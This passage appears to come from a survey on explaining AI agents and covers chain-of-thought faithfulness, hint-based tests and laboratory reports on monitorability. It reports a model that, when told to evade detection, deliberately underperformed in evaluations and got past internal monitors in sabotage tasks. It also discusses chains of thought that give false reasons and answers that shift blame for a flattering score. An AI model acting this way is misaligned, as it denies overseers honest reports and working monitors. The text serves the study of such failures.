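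Reinforcement learning then changes these probabilities. The model writes complete answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a reward model, a separate network that has learned from people's comparisons which answers they prefer. Developers call the variant with a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes it as an open challenge to explain what such training does to a language model.

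Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is the chain of thought. With x for the question, c for the chain of thought, y for the answer and M for the model, the process is

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

The sign ~ means the model draws the text at random according to its probabilities. Suppose a language model controls the courier robot. The model receives a description of the junction, writes "I would lose 2 points on average on the ice, but 2.4 to delay on the dry road", and then writes "left".

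The chain looks like a built-in explanation because it is in plain words, comes before the action, and can influence it. Each of these properties is missing from at least some earlier methods. If y depended only on c, the chain would be an intrinsic explanation, like a short decision tree. But the formula also contains x, so the answer can come directly from the question. The model might choose "left" because of a blue sign in the description and still write the sentence about the ice. The chain would then be a rationale in the sense of the Frogger studies. Rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true.

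### Hints that the chain leaves out

Researchers test for this by adding a known cause to the input, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a version of this test on three small and medium-sized models. Each model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with an added remark that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the remark very probably caused the switch, and researchers can look for it in the chain of thought.

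A common way to score the test is to call the chain unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such word checks can mislead, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, and a chain can be faithful without mentioning one. This is a fair point about the definition, since every explanation leaves something out, and an incomplete chain may still describe steps the model really used. But whether an incomplete chain is good enough depends on what the reader needs. If the courier's model turns left because a dispatcher's note recommended it, a manager looking for bad notes needs to read about the note, however accurate the rest is.

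Training can affect how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying the hint without doing the sum. The paper compares ordinary reinforcement learning with four modified forms of training that aim to make the answer depend on the chain. It reports that the modified forms made the use of hints more visible. The answers also came to depend more on the chain, so the training did more than add remarks about hints. With one of the four, the model was much more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it apparently relied on hints less.

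One of the paper's measures is H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains after someone has read the chain C. Lower is better. This measure alone would be a weak test, because a chain of invented reasons that ends by stating the answer leaves no uncertainty. The paper therefore also measures how much the answer depends on the chain and how much it bypasses the chain. The results come from a simple task whose shortcut the researchers knew in advance, and they don't show that the same training would expose a shortcut nobody had planted.

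### What the laboratories report

Companies that develop large models have people or other programs read the models' chains of thought to catch harmful plans. They call a model monitorable if this works well.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scored the chains of thought of several of the most advanced models for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They used a language model to do the scoring, after checking that it noticed deliberately damaged chains. On difficult problems, the models did well on both measures.

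Coverage resembles the sufficient explanations that Khan and colleagues computed for known MDPs, because in both cases the stated reasons are enough to justify the result. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced it, so a high coverage score is evidence of faithfulness but not proof. Emmons and colleagues also stress that they measured models under normal conditions, and that their method doesn't replace tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

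Such tests gave a worse result a year later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card, which calls the decrease "substantial". The model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks.

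OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors. The company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is reassuring if the flags are based on what the model did, but to the extent that they are based on its chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags.

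Different companies' figures are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility, but define legibility and measure faithfulness differently. The paper proposes a common scale from 0 to 4, partly because Schoen and colleagues found evidence that chains of thought may be drifting away from readable language.

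Changes to the networks could make agents' reasoning even harder to read. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason without readable steps. The Sokoban agent, which formed whole plans without producing a word, is a small example of such reasoning.

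### Older ideas on new agents

OpenAI concludes from its results that developers also need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. XRL researchers have spent twenty years explaining agents that produced no written reasoning, so their methods are obvious candidates, but few have been applied to language models.

Counterfactual tests have advanced the most. The experiment with the professor's remark works like the one in which Atrey and colleagues altered the Amidar score display. In both, researchers change one thing and check whether the behaviour and the explanation change together. This is even easier with a language model, because adding a sentence to a question doesn't require a special version of a game. Choosing what to change is the hard part. A dispatcher's note is an obvious candidate, but a long conversation contains thousands of details that could have changed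 the decision.

Researchers have also tried to trace language models' behaviour to their training data, with disappointing results. Influence functions estimate how a quantity m, such as the probability of a certain answer, would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on m = −∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error on the example, ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate the calculation. Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions have performed poorly on language models. The approximation may be too rough, and training may not have settled at the point that the formula assumes. A large change in the weights also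 need not cause a large change in what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues mention two alternatives that researchers have applied to language models: a faster approximation of Shapley values for training examples, and a method that hides parts of the data to see which ones matter.

Research on internal mechanisms now includes language models. Cheng and colleagues cite Demircan and colleagues (2024), who used sparse autoencoders to study how a language model approximates Q-learning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each nonzero number represents one understandable concept. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to name the concept beforehand.

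Behaviour measures are still only a proposal. Rachum and colleagues open their paper with a chatbot trained on human feedback that declared its love for a journalist, but they didn't apply their definition to a language model. Doing so would be harder than for the highway car, whose action probabilities researchers can read directly from the policy. If the courier's model writes a chain of thought first, the probability of turning left is a sum over every chain it could have written:

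π(left | x) = Σ M(c | x) · M(left | x, c)

Nobody can list all the chains, so researchers would have to sample some from the model. This would give them only an estimate and make it harder to calculate how the result depends on the weights.

Splitting the reward by criterion would be easy to understand, but it appears not to have been tested as an explanation of language-model agents. Suppose a customer complains about a damaged parcel. An answer that admits the robot took the icy road scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, while one that blames the weather scores 1 for accuracy and 4 for politeness. Training favours the second answer because its total is 5 rather than 4, but only the separate scores show that its lead in politeness outweighs its deficit in accuracy.

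TalkToAgent can split a reward into parts because engineers wrote the formula. A reward model is a network without such a formula, so its developers would have to train it on separate ratings for each criterion to get separate scores. The agents in the reward-bar studies chose actions by adding up the parts, but a language model doesn't use the reward model when it answers. The scores could therefore show an engineer what training encouraged, but they wouldn't explain to the customer why the model blamed the weather in her case.
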